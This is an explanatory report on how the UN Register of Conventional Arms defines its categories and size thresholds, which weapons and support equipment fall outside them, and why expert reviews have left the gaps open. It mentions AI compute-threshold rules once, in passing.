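# How category definitions and size thresholds hide weapons from arms registers, and what this means for AI declarations

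## What does an arms register count?

An arms register is a record to which states report how many weapons they hold, make or trade in each category. Governments keep such records mainly to reassure one another. A government that can see its neighbour bought forty tanks last year has less reason to prepare for four hundred. Some registers accompany binding limits, as under the naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s or the 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, while others only provide information. Every register depends on definitions that settle what a tank is, how large a gun must be to count and whose ships to include. A weapon that these definitions exclude goes unreported even when every government is honest. Rules for artificial intelligence now take the same approach, using the amount of computation that goes into training a model where an arms register uses the calibre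 of a gun.

The widest of these records is the United Nations Register of Conventional Arms (UN Register), where "conventional" excludes nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. In *Reporting to the United Nations Register of Conventional Arms for 2017*, a paper for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Siemon Wezeman (2019) called it the only global transparency instrument for arms transfers.

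### A request and an invitation

The UN General Assembly created the Register on 9 December 1991 with resolution 46/36 L, "Transparency in armaments". The aim was to prevent an "excessive and destabilizing accumulation of arms", according to a later report by government experts (United Nations, 2016). A technical panel worked out the procedures in 1992, and states began reporting in 1993, starting with transfers made in 1992.

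Participation is voluntary. The Assembly "requested" states to report how many items in seven categories they had imported and exported, but only "invited" them to report their military holdings and what they had procured from their own factories. A government could report its holdings in any form it wished and could ask the UN not to publish them, according to the UN Department for Disarmament Affairs' *United Nations Register of Conventional Arms* (2001), a handbook for the officials who fill in the forms.

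UNODA's *Note verbale UNROCA Reporting Cycle 2026* (2026) keeps this distinction. It is the latest call for returns from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, which runs the Register. States should report their transfers by 31 May, while those "in a position to do so" can "voluntarily" report holdings and national production. The office received returns from 75 of the 193 member states in 2025 and 71 in 2024. A state with no transfers should file a nil report, and a state that expects none for some time can file a rolling nil report, which is valid for three years.

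Under the guidelines in the 2001 handbook, equipment counts as transferred only if both title to it and control over it pass to another state. A government that ships tanks to its own brigade abroad has therefore not made a transfer. If it later gives those tanks to the host country, it has made one, even if the tanks stay in the same depot. Orders do not count until delivery, and each government uses its own criteria to decide when a delivery takes effect.

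### The seven categories

The table uses the definitions printed with the US Mission to the OSCE's *Report of international conventional arms transfers* (2025), a US submission to the Register. The newer text on unmanned helicopters comes from UNODA's *Armed uncrewed systems*. Direct fire means shooting along a line of sight, while indirect fire means lobbing shells in an arc at a target the crew may not see. Standard displacement is roughly the weight of a ship ready for sea but without its fuel.

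| Category | Description | Numbers |
|---|---|---|
| I. Battle tanks | Self-propelled armoured fighting vehicles, tracked or wheeled, with high mobility across country and a high level of protection | At least 16.5 metric tons unladen, and a high-velocity direct-fire main gun of at least 75 mm |
| II. Armoured combat vehicles | Self-propelled vehicles with armour and cross-country capability | Transport for a squad of four or more infantrymen, or a weapon of at least 12.5 mm, or a missile launcher |
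| III. Large-calibre artillery systems | Guns, howitzers, mortars and multiple-launch rocket systems that hit surface targets mainly by indirect fire | 75 mm and above |
| IV. Combat aircraft and unmanned combat aerial vehicles | Fixed-wing or variable-geometry aircraft, manned (a) or unmanned (b), "designed, equipped or modified" to attack targets; manned versions for electronic warfare, suppression of air defences or reconnaissance also count | None |
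| V. Attack helicopters and rotary-wing unmanned combat aerial vehicles | Rotary-wing aircraft, manned (a) or unmanned (b), with anti-armour, air-to-surface, air-to-subsurface or air-to-air weapons and an integrated system to aim them; manned versions for reconnaissance or electronic warfare also count | None |
| VI. Warships | Vessels and submarines armed and equipped for military use | 500 metric tons standard displacement; below that, only with missiles or torpedoes that reach at least 25 km |
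| VII. Missiles and missile launchers | (a) Rockets, ballistic missiles and cruise missiles, with their purpose-built launchers, unless another category covers them; ground-to-air missiles stay out. (b) Man-portable air-defence systems | At least 25 km for (a); none for (b) |

The effect of missing a size threshold depends on the category. A tank must meet both the weight and the calibre thresholds, but a vehicle that is too light is rarely left out of the register, because almost anything with armour and a 75 mm gun also qualifies as an armoured combat vehicle. Warships have no such lower category, so a gunboat of 499 tons is not counted unless it carries long-range missiles or torpedoes.

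The register sets no size threshold for aircraft. It classifies them by what they were designed, equipped or modified to do, so the official filling in the form has to use judgement. In the 2023 figures, American officials listed the UH-60M, best known as a transport helicopter, under attack helicopters, and the P-8, a maritime patrol aircraft, under combat aircraft. Both can carry weapons, so both entries may well be right, but another government with the same aircraft could read the definitions more narrowly and report none.

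Expert groups review the category descriptions about every three years and have lowered some of the size thresholds. According to UNIDIR (2025), the UN's disarmament research institute, the minimum artillery calibre fell from 100 mm to 75 mm in 2003, and the warship minimum fell from 750 tons to 500. The United States reported 28 mortars of 81 mm calibre for Iraq in 2018 as large-calibre artillery (category III). Under the old 100 mm threshold, those mortars would not have counted in that category. In December 2025 the General Assembly decided to adapt the Register's scope again, along the lines the Secretary-General had recommended that year. The call for national reports two months later still referred to seven main categories, with small arms alongside them.

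Small arms are the "plus one" in what officials call the "seven plus one" formula. For years states could mention pistols and rifles only as background information. In 2016 a group of experts proposed that states report transfers of small arms in parallel with the seven categories, on a separate form and for a trial period, as a step towards a possible eighth category. According to UNODA, the successor group of 2022 recommended placing a description of small arms and light weapons directly below the seven. The list on UNODA's main page for the Register runs from revolvers, rifles and sub-machine guns up to heavy machine guns, recoilless rifles, portable missile launchers and mortars below 75 mm. The calibre limit for artillery therefore also determines which form a mortar is reported on. In 2018 the United States put its 81 mm mortars for Iraq on the main form and 22 smaller ones for Niger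 on the form for light weapons. In its latest wording, the Assembly asks states "in a position to do so" to report small arms.

### What one national total tells a reader

The US Department of State's *Report of international conventional arms transfers* (2020) is a good specimen of an aggregate report, meaning one that gives a single total per category without units, locations or, often, models. It covers calendar year 2018, although the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), whose members exchange their UN returns, circulated it only on 13 May 2020. The United States accepted the invitation to declare its holdings, then and again for 2023:

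| US military holdings | Calendar year 2018 | Calendar year 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Battle tanks | 6,169 | 4,114 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 17,420 | 10,800 |
| Large-calibre artillery systems | 6,090 | 4,798 |
| Combat aircraft | 3,742 | 3,612 |
| Armed drones, fixed-wing | no row | 498 |
| Attack helicopters | 1,071 | 924 |
| Warships | 274 | 291 |
| Missiles and missile launchers | 6,476 | 55,637 |

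The American return is useful because it tells readers the scale of the country's arsenal from an official source. They can compare it with the return of any other state that declares its holdings, and ask the State Department about a figure that looks odd. Giving other governments official figures they can question is a large part of the purpose of a confidence-building measure.

The department named models in the export table, which shows that Morocco received 172 M1A1 tanks, but it left the description column blank in the holdings table, as the rules allow. Readers therefore cannot tell how many of the 6,169 tanks were modern, how many had crews and how many were in storage. In the warship total of 274, an aircraft carrier and a 500-ton ship each count as one. Readers also cannot tell whether that total includes cutters like those that the United States gave to the Philippines and Viet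 Nam that year and reported as warship exports.

Comparing returns from different years is also difficult. Tank holdings fell by 2,055 between the two returns. Scrapping, gifts to allies or a decision to stop counting stored hulls could each produce that fall, and the 70 tank exports in the 2023 return explain little of it. The missile figure grew more than eightfold, but according to a note beside it, the later figure combines both halves of category VII, while the earlier row was labelled as the first half only. Readers cannot tell how much of the growth is in missiles and how much comes from a change in recording. The 2018 return has no row for armed drones under holdings, yet its export table lists two MQ-9 Reapers for the United Kingdom. The American drones of that year were either included in the combat aircraft total or missing from the holdings table.

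### Three filters and a sum

Behind each of these totals stand three tests, which an item must pass together.

The category is the defined class of item, such as battle tanks or warships, and the item has to fit its description. The threshold is the size or performance value at which the item begins to count, such as 75 mm or 25 km. An exclusion removes a type of item, owner or use whatever its size. A ground-to-air missile with a range of 100 km shows how the three can part company: it is a missile, it flies four times as far as it needs to, and it still adds nothing to category VII, because the description shuts out ground-to-air missiles by name. (Shoulder-fired ones came back in as a special case.)

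For a category *k*, the reported total is a sum over every item *i* that the state owns:

$$R_k = \sum_i C_k(i) \cdot T_k(i) \cdot X_k(i)$$

Each factor is 1 or 0. *C* is 1 if the item fits the category, *T* is 1 if it reaches the threshold, and *X* is 1 if no exclusion applies. An item counts only if all three factors are 1. For exports and imports, the sum covers items transferred during the year. A threshold can be met in more than one way. For warships, *T* is 1 if the ship is large, or if it is smaller but carries long-range weapons.

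The formula gives a number of items. What a reader usually wants is a share: how much of the capability that matters do the reported items represent? Call this the coverage of the report:

$$\text{Coverage} = \frac{\text{reported capability}}{\text{relevant capability}}$$

The numerator is the total capability of the relevant items the state reported, and the denominator is the total capability of all relevant items, reported or not. Neither total is in the state's return, so an outside analyst has to decide which items are relevant and how to weight them. The resulting ratio can vary widely with those choices.

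An invented navy has ten frigates of 4,000 tons each, five 400-ton boats whose missiles reach 40 km, thirty 450-ton boats with only guns, and four unarmed supply ships of 20,000 tons each. Its return accurately lists 15 warships, because the frigates qualify by size and the missile boats by their weapons. That covers 15 of the 45 armed ships, or 33 percent, but 42,000 of their 55,500 tons, or 76 percent. The supply ships matter for how long the fleet can stay at sea, and including them lowers coverage by tonnage to 31 percent.

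### Omission, redesign, relabelling and false reports

The thirty gunboats are missing from that navy's return, and their absence could have come about in quite different ways.

Suppose the navy bought 450-ton boats because its coast is shallow. The officials who fill in the UN form leave the boats out because the definition does not cover them. This omission is lawful and follows the UN's instructions.

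Now suppose the admirals wanted 550-ton boats but told the shipyard to make them a hundred tons lighter so that they wouldn't be counted. This is redesign. The return is as lawful as before, but the threshold has changed the fleet. When many designers do this, an unusual number of items end up just below the threshold.

Relabelling changes how a weapon is classified without changing the hardware. For example, a navy can call a 600-ton ship a fisheries protection vessel or transfer it to the coast guard. This makes no difference if the definition depends on tonnage, but a definition that covers ships "armed and equipped for military use" leaves room for legal argument. The same relabelling may therefore be lawful under one text and a clear breach under another.

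False reporting occurs when the ship passes all three filters but the government leaves it out anyway, or enters a wrong number on purpose. The remedy is inspection or a second source of information, not better definitions.

All four look alike in the register, since each yields a lower number than an outsider expected. An outsider needs evidence of why the designers chose a weapon's size to tell lawful omission from redesign, and a second count to catch a false report. The UN Register is designed to provide a second count for transfers, because the exporter and importer are both supposed to report each deal. Wezeman compared their reports for 2017. He set aside six Italian entries that named no recipient, which left 300 lines of reported exports. Only 20 matched an importer's entry, even though he accepted differences of up to a quarter in the numbers. Another 61 conflicted with the importer's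 entry, and 141 had no counterpart, often because the importing state had filed nothing. The remaining 78 involved goods outside the seven categories, items not for military use, or mistakes in the number of units.

Those 61 conflicts may have innocent explanations. Governments date transfers by different criteria, and some make simple errors, as when Japan's return listed as exports what were clearly imports. The 78 stray lines even suggest over-reporting, since they include goods that states did not have to report. The exercise does show that the built-in check seldom works. The check also exists only for trade, because no foreign government files a matching return for a country's holdings, such as the 6,169 American tanks.

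### What the 90 percent measures

UNODA estimates that the Register captures around 90 percent of the volume of the global arms trade, and the 2016 experts gave the same share for international transfers. The figure covers only trade, so it doesn't show how many of the world's weapons the Register captures.

The register can cover most of the arms trade even though few states report, because a handful of countries sell most of the arms. By March 2019 only 48 states had reported for 2017, but they included nine of the ten largest exporters. According to SIPRI, those nine accounted for 86 percent of all major arms exports between 2013 and 2017. Smaller exporters added a little more, and on that basis Wezeman judged the UN's estimate of the register's coverage sound. He found that importers' own reports covered substantially less than half of the trade. Half of all reported export entries named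 a recipient that had not submitted a report.

The coverage estimate divides reported transfers by all transfers, so a tank that a country builds for its own army appears in neither figure. For the states with the largest arms industries, this leaves out nearly all their weapons. The United States reported no imports for 2018, a year in which it procured 58 combat aircraft and 9 warships from its own production. For 2023 it reported a single import entry, 253 missiles from Canada. States are also invited to declare their holdings, but they may decline. If the United States had declined for 2018, its return would still have counted as full participation, and readers would have learned about the 172 tanks it sent to Morocco but not the 6,169 it held.

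## Which weapons fall outside the UN Register's categories?

Even if a government reports all its trade and holdings accurately, its return will still leave out a good part of its armed forces' equipment. The seven categories cover most of the large machines that fire on an enemy. They omit several kinds of weapon and nearly all the equipment that carries the listed weapons to battle, finds their targets and keeps them running. Military planners use the term "force multiplier" for equipment, such as a tanker aircraft, that makes other weapons more effective without being a listed weapon.

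### Aircraft that do not attack

Category IV covers only aircraft designed, equipped or modified to attack targets, so the Register's form leaves out tankers, airborne-warning aircraft and transport aircraft. Tankers refuel fighters in flight, so the fighters can strike more distant targets or stay longer over an area. Airborne-warning aircraft carry a large radar high above the ground, and their crews can spot low-flying intruders early and direct fighters towards them. Transport aircraft deliver troops, vehicles and parachutists.

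The Register makes an exception for special versions of combat aircraft. A fighter rebuilt to jam radars or photograph enemy positions counts even if its guns have been removed, while an airliner with the same equipment does not. When the UN split the category into manned and unmanned aircraft in 2016, it kept this exception only for manned aircraft, according to the old and new wordings in *Scope of items & national control lists*, a briefing to states in the Arms Trade Treaty (Holtom, 2025). A reconnaissance jet with a pilot can therefore count when an unarmed drone that photographs the same trenches does not. Armies use such drones to find targets for their artillery and correct its fire, so leaving them out makes it much harder to judge how dangerous a given number of howitzers is.

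Category V sets a stricter test for helicopters, which must have both weapons and an integrated system to aim them. Helicopters that land troops behind enemy lines usually have neither, so governments can leave them out of their reports. The American entry for the UH-60M suggests that some governments report such aircraft anyway.

### Bridge-layers and recovery vehicles

An armoured bridge-layer carries a folding bridge and lays it across a ditch or stream so tanks can cross. A recovery vehicle tows damaged or bogged-down tanks back to the workshop. An armoured force without these vehicles can stall at the first demolished bridge, and it permanently loses many tanks it could have repaired.

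An unarmed bridge-layer falls outside category II because it has neither the troop space nor a weapon of at least 12.5 mm. The weapon must also be "integral or organic", to use the wording of an American export regulation with nearly the same definition, which CustomsMobile reproduces as *Supplement No. 7 to Part 742*. A recovery vehicle with a mounted 12.7 mm machine gun arguably qualifies, although buyers would not choose it for the gun.

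Governments do not always apply the definition so strictly. In a report under the Arms Trade Treaty, which uses the same categories, the Dutch foreign ministry listed 15 vehicles on Leopard 1 tank hulls as armoured combat vehicles. They were three anti-aircraft vehicles, six bridge-layers, five engineering vehicles and one recovery vehicle. Another government exporting the same vehicles could have reported only the three with anti-aircraft guns and defended its report just as well.

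### Where an item goes when it misses a threshold

A tank below the weight limit still counts as an armoured combat vehicle, as the United Nations experts noted in 2016 when they considered dropping that limit. But that category gives one number for all its vehicles, so a reader cannot tell a 16-ton vehicle with a 105 mm gun from a personnel carrier with a machine gun.

The small-arms form covers light mortars that fall below the artillery limit, but it does not cover every gun below that limit, because it includes only weapons that people can carry. A towed 57 mm gun is below the artillery limit but too heavy to carry, so it appears on neither form.

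The Register covers patrol boats below the tonnage limit only if they carry long-range missiles or torpedoes. Boats without these weapons fall outside it, though navies use them to guard ports, stop merchant ships, lay mines and land raiding parties. The reported number of warships can therefore change when a navy fits or removes these weapons, even if no one builds or scraps a ship.

### Missiles, bombs and shells

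The Register's categories exclude ground-to-air missiles, except shoulder-fired ones. These missiles protect cities, airfields and armies by making it dangerous for enemy aircraft to approach. Category II covers armoured cross-country vehicles with missile launchers and does not specify the missile's target, so it includes some air-defence launchers but not those on ordinary trucks. Someone reading a state's return may therefore see a few extra armoured vehicles without knowing that they form an air-defence system.

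The Register also excludes missiles with a range below 25 km. This leaves out most anti-tank missiles, since crews fire them at vehicles a few kilometres away. Portable launchers for them go on the small-arms form, and a helicopter that carries them may count under category V, but the missiles themselves appear nowhere in the Register. Kervers (1998), in *Enhancing the Value of the United Nations Register of Conventional Arms*, recalled that the expert group he sat on the year before had discussed both the range limit and the ground-to-air exclusion at length. Governments have therefore known about these gaps almost from the beginning.

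The categories leave out unguided bombs and artillery shells because they list the aircraft and guns that deliver them instead. An army's stock of ammunition largely decides how long it can fight, but a return with 100 howitzers looks the same whether their owner has shells for three days or for a year. Some newer munitions are harder to classify. A glide bomb can coast well beyond 25 km on folding wings, but it has no engine, so an official could reasonably doubt whether it is a missile.

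### Ten types of equipment, counted three ways

The force below is invented, including every weight and price. Its government declares all its holdings and applies the definitions strictly. The example leaves out ammunition and small arms to keep the arithmetic short.

| Equipment | Number | Tons each | Cost each ($ million) | Place in the return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battle tanks | 100 | 55 | 6 | Category I |
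| Light tanks with a 76 mm gun | 40 | 15 | 3 | Category II |
| Unarmed bridge-layers | 20 | 45 | 5 | None |
| Fighters | 40 | 10 | 60 | Category IV |
| Tanker aircraft | 4 | 80 | 200 | None |
| Airborne-warning aircraft | 3 | 50 | 400 | None |
| Unarmed reconnaissance drones | 150 | 0.2 | 1 | None |
| Ground-to-air missile launchers on trucks | 36 | 20 | 40 | None |
| Frigates | 4 | 4,000 | 500 | Category VI |
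| Patrol boats with guns only | 20 | 300 | 20 | None |

Only four of the ten types appear in the return. To find the coverage, give each type *j* a weight *w* and multiply it by the number *n* of items:

$$\text{Coverage} = \frac{\sum_{j \in \text{reported}} n_j w_j}{\sum_{\text{all } j} n_j w_j}$$

Setting *w* to 1 counts items. Setting it to the tons or the price of one item gives coverage by tonnage or by cost.

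| Measure | Whole force | Reported | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of items | 417 | 184 | 44% |
| Tonnage | 30,620 | 22,500 | 73% |
| Cost ($ million) | 9,210 | 5,120 | 56% |

The return covers nearly three quarters of the force by tonnage but less than half by number, and an analyst could truthfully report either figure. Most of the difference comes from four frigates, which make up one percent of the items but more than half of the weight, so any measure based on tonnage mainly reflects the navy. Without the frigates, coverage would be 44 percent by number, 44 percent by tonnage and 43 percent by cost.

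The same figures show how unevenly the thresholds work. Without an armoured-vehicle category to cover the 40 light tanks, coverage by number would drop from 44 to 35 percent. If the navy put missiles with a range of 30 km on its 20 patrol boats, the return would include the same boats it had left out a year earlier, and coverage by tonnage would rise from 73 to 93 percent, not counting the weight of the missiles.

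Cost is perhaps the least bad of the three measures, because governments tend to pay more for equipment that does more. But all three count each item separately, so they miss how a force multiplier changes what other items can do. Suppose each of the 40 fighters can spend one hour over a distant target, and the four tankers raise that to three hours. The fighters' total time over the target rises from 40 hours to 120. The air force's return lists 40 fighters in either case, and a share calculated by number, tonnage or cost would not show the increase.

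### Uncrewed boats and submarines

All the equipment in the invented force existed when the UN drew up the categories in the early 1990s. Armed boats without a crew are a newer problem, and the gap in their case comes mainly from a change in technology. The fullest account is *Changing Tides in Maritime Warfare*, a UNIDIR study by García García, Grand-Clément and Holtom (2025). The study uses the term "uncrewed maritime systems" for craft that travel on or under the water with nobody on board, whether an operator steers them remotely or they navigate by themselves.

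The researchers searched open sources from 2019 to 2024 and collected information on 60 military systems from 17 countries, most of them in Asia, Europe and North America. They also verified 43 attacks that used armed craft of this kind. The yearly number rose from one in 2019 to at least 22 in 2024. All but two took place in the Black Sea, as part of Russia's war against Ukraine, or in the Red Sea, where the Houthi movement in Yemen attacked merchant shipping.

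Almost half of the 60 systems carry weapons or could carry them, and only 7 percent clearly cannot. The researchers found too little information to classify the rest. They classified 62 percent of the surface craft as weaponized but could not determine the status of 53 percent of the underwater craft. Manufacturers often wrote only "explosives", without the weapon type and range that a buyer or an arms-control official would want to know.

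These craft meet neither of the Register's tests for a warship, displacement and missile range. Most displace ten tons or less, and none with a published weight exceeds 500 tons. Most of those known to carry weapons weigh between one and ten tons, and their missiles reach less than 11 km, short of the 25 km minimum.

The boats that drew the most attention to these systems resemble a kayak or a small speedboat. They carry explosives and blow up when they hit the target, without launching anything. Some of the systems in the study can travel more than 1,000 km, but the only range that matters under the definition is that of a vessel's missiles and torpedoes. Category VI therefore covers a frigate but not an explosive boat that crosses half the Black Sea to sink it.

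At least one system, the Turkish Marlin, does qualify. This surface craft has fired a missile with a range of 40 to 50 km, so it counts as a warship whatever it weighs. If a state exported one, a reader of the Register could identify it only if an official had written the model in the column for descriptions. Otherwise it would appear as one warship, just as a frigate would.

García García and colleagues set out four options for the expert group that was reviewing the Register at the time:

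- **Keep the thresholds and ask for a label.** States would report any uncrewed vessel that meets the present tests and note that it has no crew. The 2022 expert group had already recommended this. The researchers expect it to add little information, because so few craft meet the tests.
- **Lower the thresholds.** This would bring in more uncrewed craft, but also crewed coastal patrol boats, which the researchers do not regard as a threat to international peace. They doubted that the experts would agree to the extra paperwork.
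- **Add a subcategory.** Category VI would get a new title and a separate description for armed uncrewed craft, while the description of crewed warships would stay as it is. The UN has already done this for aircraft and helicopters.
- **Create a new category.** Armed uncrewed craft would get a category of their own. The researchers thought this unlikely, since the UN had fitted aerial drones into the existing categories.

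The weights in the study are strong evidence against lowering the tonnage limit to cover these craft. The limit would have to fall from 500 tons to 10 to include a ten-ton craft, and even the 150 tons that the 2016 experts considered would have left most of these craft out. A separate description could cover them by what they do, without changing the size limit for crewed ships.

The study cannot show how many actual transfers the Register misses. Its 60 systems are development programmes, some of which may never produce a boat for export, and nobody collects systematic figures on sales. Many of the craft used in attacks also never crossed a border as finished weapons. The armed groups in the study mostly used improvised vessels, such as converted speedboats and fishing boats. García García and colleagues acknowledge a related objection, that even a perfect category for transfers would miss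 craft that a state builds for itself. They reply that all the categories share this weakness, and suggest that states could discuss reporting domestic procurement on the same terms as trade. That is a fair answer for states, but a militia's speedboats would still go unreported.

### Is a drone that explodes an aircraft or a missile?

A loitering munition is a small aircraft with a built-in warhead. It circles over an area until its operator or its software finds a target, then dives and explodes. Other one-way attack drones fly straight to a point chosen before launch. UNODA uses "one-way drones" as another name for loitering munitions and treats them as a type of armed uncrewed aerial vehicle. It quotes the Register's two descriptions of armed drones but does not assign loitering munitions to either.

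Category IV covers unmanned fixed-wing aircraft that engage targets "by employing" missiles, rockets, bombs, guns or "other weapons of destruction". This wording can be read to include drones with built-in warheads, since a warhead is a weapon of destruction. It can also be read to exclude them, on the grounds that an aircraft employs a weapon by firing or dropping it, and a machine that destroys itself on impact is a munition. The case for including drones with rotors is weaker, because category V also requires an integrated system for controlling and aiming the weapons. A shop-bought quadcopter with a grenade taped underneath would probably not meet that description.

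If the drone is a munition, it is much like a cruise missile, because it has wings, an engine and a warhead and does not come back. It would then belong in category VII, where the 25 km threshold applies. A drone that flies only 15 km would therefore not count, although it would count as an aircraft under category IV. The small-arms form would also leave out many short-range drones, because it covers portable weapons that launch a projectile "by the action of an explosive", and many small drones take off from a catapult or use their own electric motors.

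This choice can outweigh everything else in a return when coverage is measured by number. If the invented force gains 2,000 one-way attack drones, each weighing 0.2 tons and costing $50,000, coverage by number falls from 44 to 8 percent when the official leaves them out and rises to 90 percent when the official includes them. The same decision changes coverage by tonnage or cost by only about one percentage point.

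The row the official chooses also matters. Another 2,000 items would make the number of armed drones in the American return for 2023 five times as large, up from 498, but would add less than 4 percent to the 55,637 missiles and launchers, which a foreign reader would hardly notice. Holtom listed greater clarity about uncrewed systems among the proposals before the 2024–25 expert group, so governments had evidently not yet agreed on one reading of the categories.

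### The same list in the Arms Trade Treaty

Gaps in the Register's categories matter more widely because other agreements use them too. The most important is the Arms Trade Treaty, which came into force in December 2014 and requires its members to control their arms exports. It covers the Register's seven categories plus small arms and light weapons. According to García García and colleagues, 116 states belonged to the treaty in January 2025, and 113 of them had to file annual reports on their arms trade. The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe and an inter-American convention on weapons purchases also use the Register's categories.

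The treaty also requires each member's national definitions to cover at least what the Register's descriptions covered when the treaty came into force, so later additions to the Register do not raise that minimum. This may make little difference for fixed-wing drones, because the 2014 text on combat aircraft did not say that an aircraft needed a pilot. But if states adopted a new subcategory for uncrewed boats at the UN, they would have no duty to apply it under the treaty.

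Control Arms, a coalition that campaigns for tighter rules on the arms trade, criticised this list at a meeting of the treaty's working groups in March 2026. Linney (2026) argued in the coalition's statement, *ATT Scope*, that some groups already thought the list too limited and out of date when states adopted the treaty. She said the treaty does not control explosive weapons unless they are tied to one of the seven categories. Her examples of weapons left out were mortars below 75 mm, grenades, military explosives, and rockets and bombs that are not part of a missile system. She added that autonomous weapons, some uncrewed systems and directed-energy weapons, which damage a target with a beam, may also escape control, depending on how each state interprets the text. Control Arms asked for a proper discussion of how to close these gaps. Uncrewed boats were on the agenda of the same working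 group that month, according to slides in Small Arms Survey's *Maritime Security and the ATT* (2026).

Some of Linney's examples are stronger than others. The treaty covers light weapons, and UNODA includes mortars below 75 mm in its list of them. The treaty also requires members to control exports of ammunition that its listed weapons fire, launch or deliver, which should include bombs made for combat aircraft. Hand grenades and bulk military explosives are better examples, because they can be used without a listed weapon. Linney claims only that systems using new technology "may" fall outside, and the competing readings of loitering munitions support that claim.

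Defenders of the categories reply that nobody meant them to describe a whole military. Kervers wrote that governments modeled the seven categories on the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe and chose them to cover major weapons that a state could use in a surprise attack. Some members of the 2016 expert group similarly called the categories "weapons indispensable to offensive operations" and feared that adding small arms would blur that idea. Others answered that the Register exists to identify excessive accumulations of arms, whatever each weapon's characteristics.

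The defence works well for pistols and grenades in a register meant to warn of an invasion, but less well for the Arms Trade Treaty. The treaty requires governments to consider whether the arms they export might be used to commit atrocities, and a crate of grenades can matter more to that assessment than a frigate.

Even for the Register, this argument does not explain all the omissions. Kervers conceded that "there probably is no such thing as a purely defensive weapon", and an army that advances under the cover of ground-to-air missiles is using them to attack. The argument is even weaker for tanker aircraft and bridge-layers. An air force may need tankers to reach a distant country in a surprise attack, and an armoured column that must cross a river early in an attack needs bridge-layers as much as tanks.

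## Why have governments left the gaps open?

Governments have known about most of these gaps for decades, and at first they meant to widen the Register quickly. The General Assembly's 1991 resolution invited states to declare holdings and domestic purchases only "pending the expansion of the Register", according to a 2003 United Nations expert report. The resolution also led the Secretary-General to convene a panel to work out how to add further categories. The Register still has seven main categories, and declaring holdings and domestic purchases is still optional.

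Four explanations are worth testing. Governments may want to hide the weapons the Register leaves out, or they may think it should cover only weapons for attack. They may want to limit the paperwork. Or most may favour change, but the expert groups' rules let a few states block it.

### What the expert groups changed

For each review, the Secretary-General appoints a group of governmental experts, most of them diplomats and defence officials. The group usually holds three sessions over a few months and writes one report with recommendations. The General Assembly then decides on these recommendations. It endorsed those of every group from 1994 to 2013, according to the United Nations expert report of 2016. The table combines the history in that report with the later changes in Holtom's briefing.

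| Review | Change to what states report |
|---|---|
| 2003 | Artillery from 75 mm instead of 100 mm; shoulder-fired air-defence missiles added to category VII |
| 2006 | Warships from 500 metric tons instead of 750 |
| 2009 | No change to the categories |
| 2013 | Advice to report armed drones under categories IV and V |
| 2016 | Armed fixed-wing drones written into category IV; small arms on a separate form for a trial period |
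| 2022 | Armed drones with rotors written into category V; small arms described directly below the seven categories |

In his foreword to the 2003 United Nations report, Secretary-General Kofi Annan gave the reasons for the first two changes. The lower artillery limit would make the Register more relevant to several regions, particularly in Africa, where armies use smaller guns and mortars. Adding shoulder-fired missiles would help keep them away from terrorists.

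The hope for Africa did not come true. Seventeen African states reported in 2003, but an average of only five a year did so in 2008–2011 and one a year in 2012–2015. None reported in 2015. The lower calibre limit added so little work that it is very unlikely to have caused this collapse, but it did not prevent it either.

Armed drones show how long it can take to close a gap that a new technology opens. The 2006 group began to discuss them, and the 2013 group advised states to report them under the existing aircraft and helicopter categories. The 2016 group added fixed-wing drones to category IV but put off adding drones with rotors to category V, partly because it saw limited evidence that anyone was trading them. It asked states to mention any such trade in the comments column. Category V was changed to include them in 2022, sixteen years after the discussion began. Waiting until a weapon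 is traded before defining it saves officials some work, but it means the Register describes the weapon clearly only after it has started to spread.

### What the 2016 group put off

The 2016 group had members from 16 countries, including China, Russia and the United States. It examined changes to all seven categories but adopted only one change. The last column of the table shows which ideas reappeared in Holtom's list of the proposals before the third subsequent group in February 2025.

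| Proposal in 2016 | Result in 2016 | On the 2025 list? |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the 16.5-ton minimum for tanks | Put off | No |
| Add armoured vehicles for reconnaissance, command, electronic warfare, recovery, tank transport, bridge-laying and water crossing | Put off | Yes |
| Lower the artillery minimum to 50 mm or 35 mm | Put off | No |
| Add aircraft for reconnaissance, command, electronic warfare, refuelling and airdrops | Put off | Yes |
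| Write armed fixed-wing drones into category IV | Adopted | – |
| Add helicopters for troop transport, mine-laying, command and similar tasks | Put off | Yes |
| Write armed drones with rotors into category V | Put off, adopted in 2022 | – |
| Lower the warship minimum to 150 tons | Put off | Yes, without a figure |
| Lower or remove the range limit for missiles | Put off | Yes |
| Add ground-to-air missiles | Put off | Yes |
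| Make small arms an eighth category | Trial with a separate form | Yes |
| Request figures on domestic purchases on the same terms as trade | Stayed voluntary | No |

The experts asked the next group to reconsider the delayed proposals rather than rejecting them, as the 2003 group had done with the changes it could not agree on. When every group renews a delay, the effect is much the same as a refusal, but no government has to defend it in public. The 2000 group had already examined force multipliers at length, so that idea has now been under discussion for a quarter of a century. Kervers's account of the 1997 group shows that the range limit and the ground-to-air exclusion have been under discussion even longer.

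The 2016 United Nations report gives little reasoning for most of these delays, though it gives some for the artillery proposal. The experts noted that any change would have to take account of the argument over small arms, since lowering the limit moves the border between heavy and light weapons. They also pointed out that a lower limit would affect the category's focus on indirect fire. Many guns between 35 and 75 mm fire directly at aircraft or vehicles, so including them would have meant changing the category's purpose.

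Every change the groups did agree on added weapons or clarified which weapons count, and none added equipment that only supports weapons.

### What changed in 2025?

The latest group, chaired by Argentina, sent its report (A/80/121) to the General Assembly in 2025. In December the Assembly adopted the group's recommendations on the Register's scope in resolution 80/28, by 150 votes to none with 25 abstentions, and set the next review for 2027 to 2028.

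We have not found a copy of A/80/121, so we cannot confirm the exact changes to the category descriptions. In March 2026, UNODA's list of the group's documents did not include the final report. Its main page for the Register still showed the 2022 category headings, and the latest resolution listed there was from 2022.

The call for national returns in February 2026 still listed small arms separately from the seven categories, so they probably did not become an eighth. A lower tonnage limit or a new description for uncrewed boats would not have shown up in that call, because either could fit inside category VI.

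The large majority for the resolution is a poor guide to how many states will act on it. Assembly resolutions on the Register won 156 votes in 2011 and 154 in 2013, and up to 2016 no state had ever voted against one. Of the 163 states that supported at least one of those two resolutions, 69 sent no return from 2011 to 2015. Even among the 96 states that co-sponsored the 2011 resolution, 24 sent nothing in those years.

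### Do governments want to hide the missing weapons?

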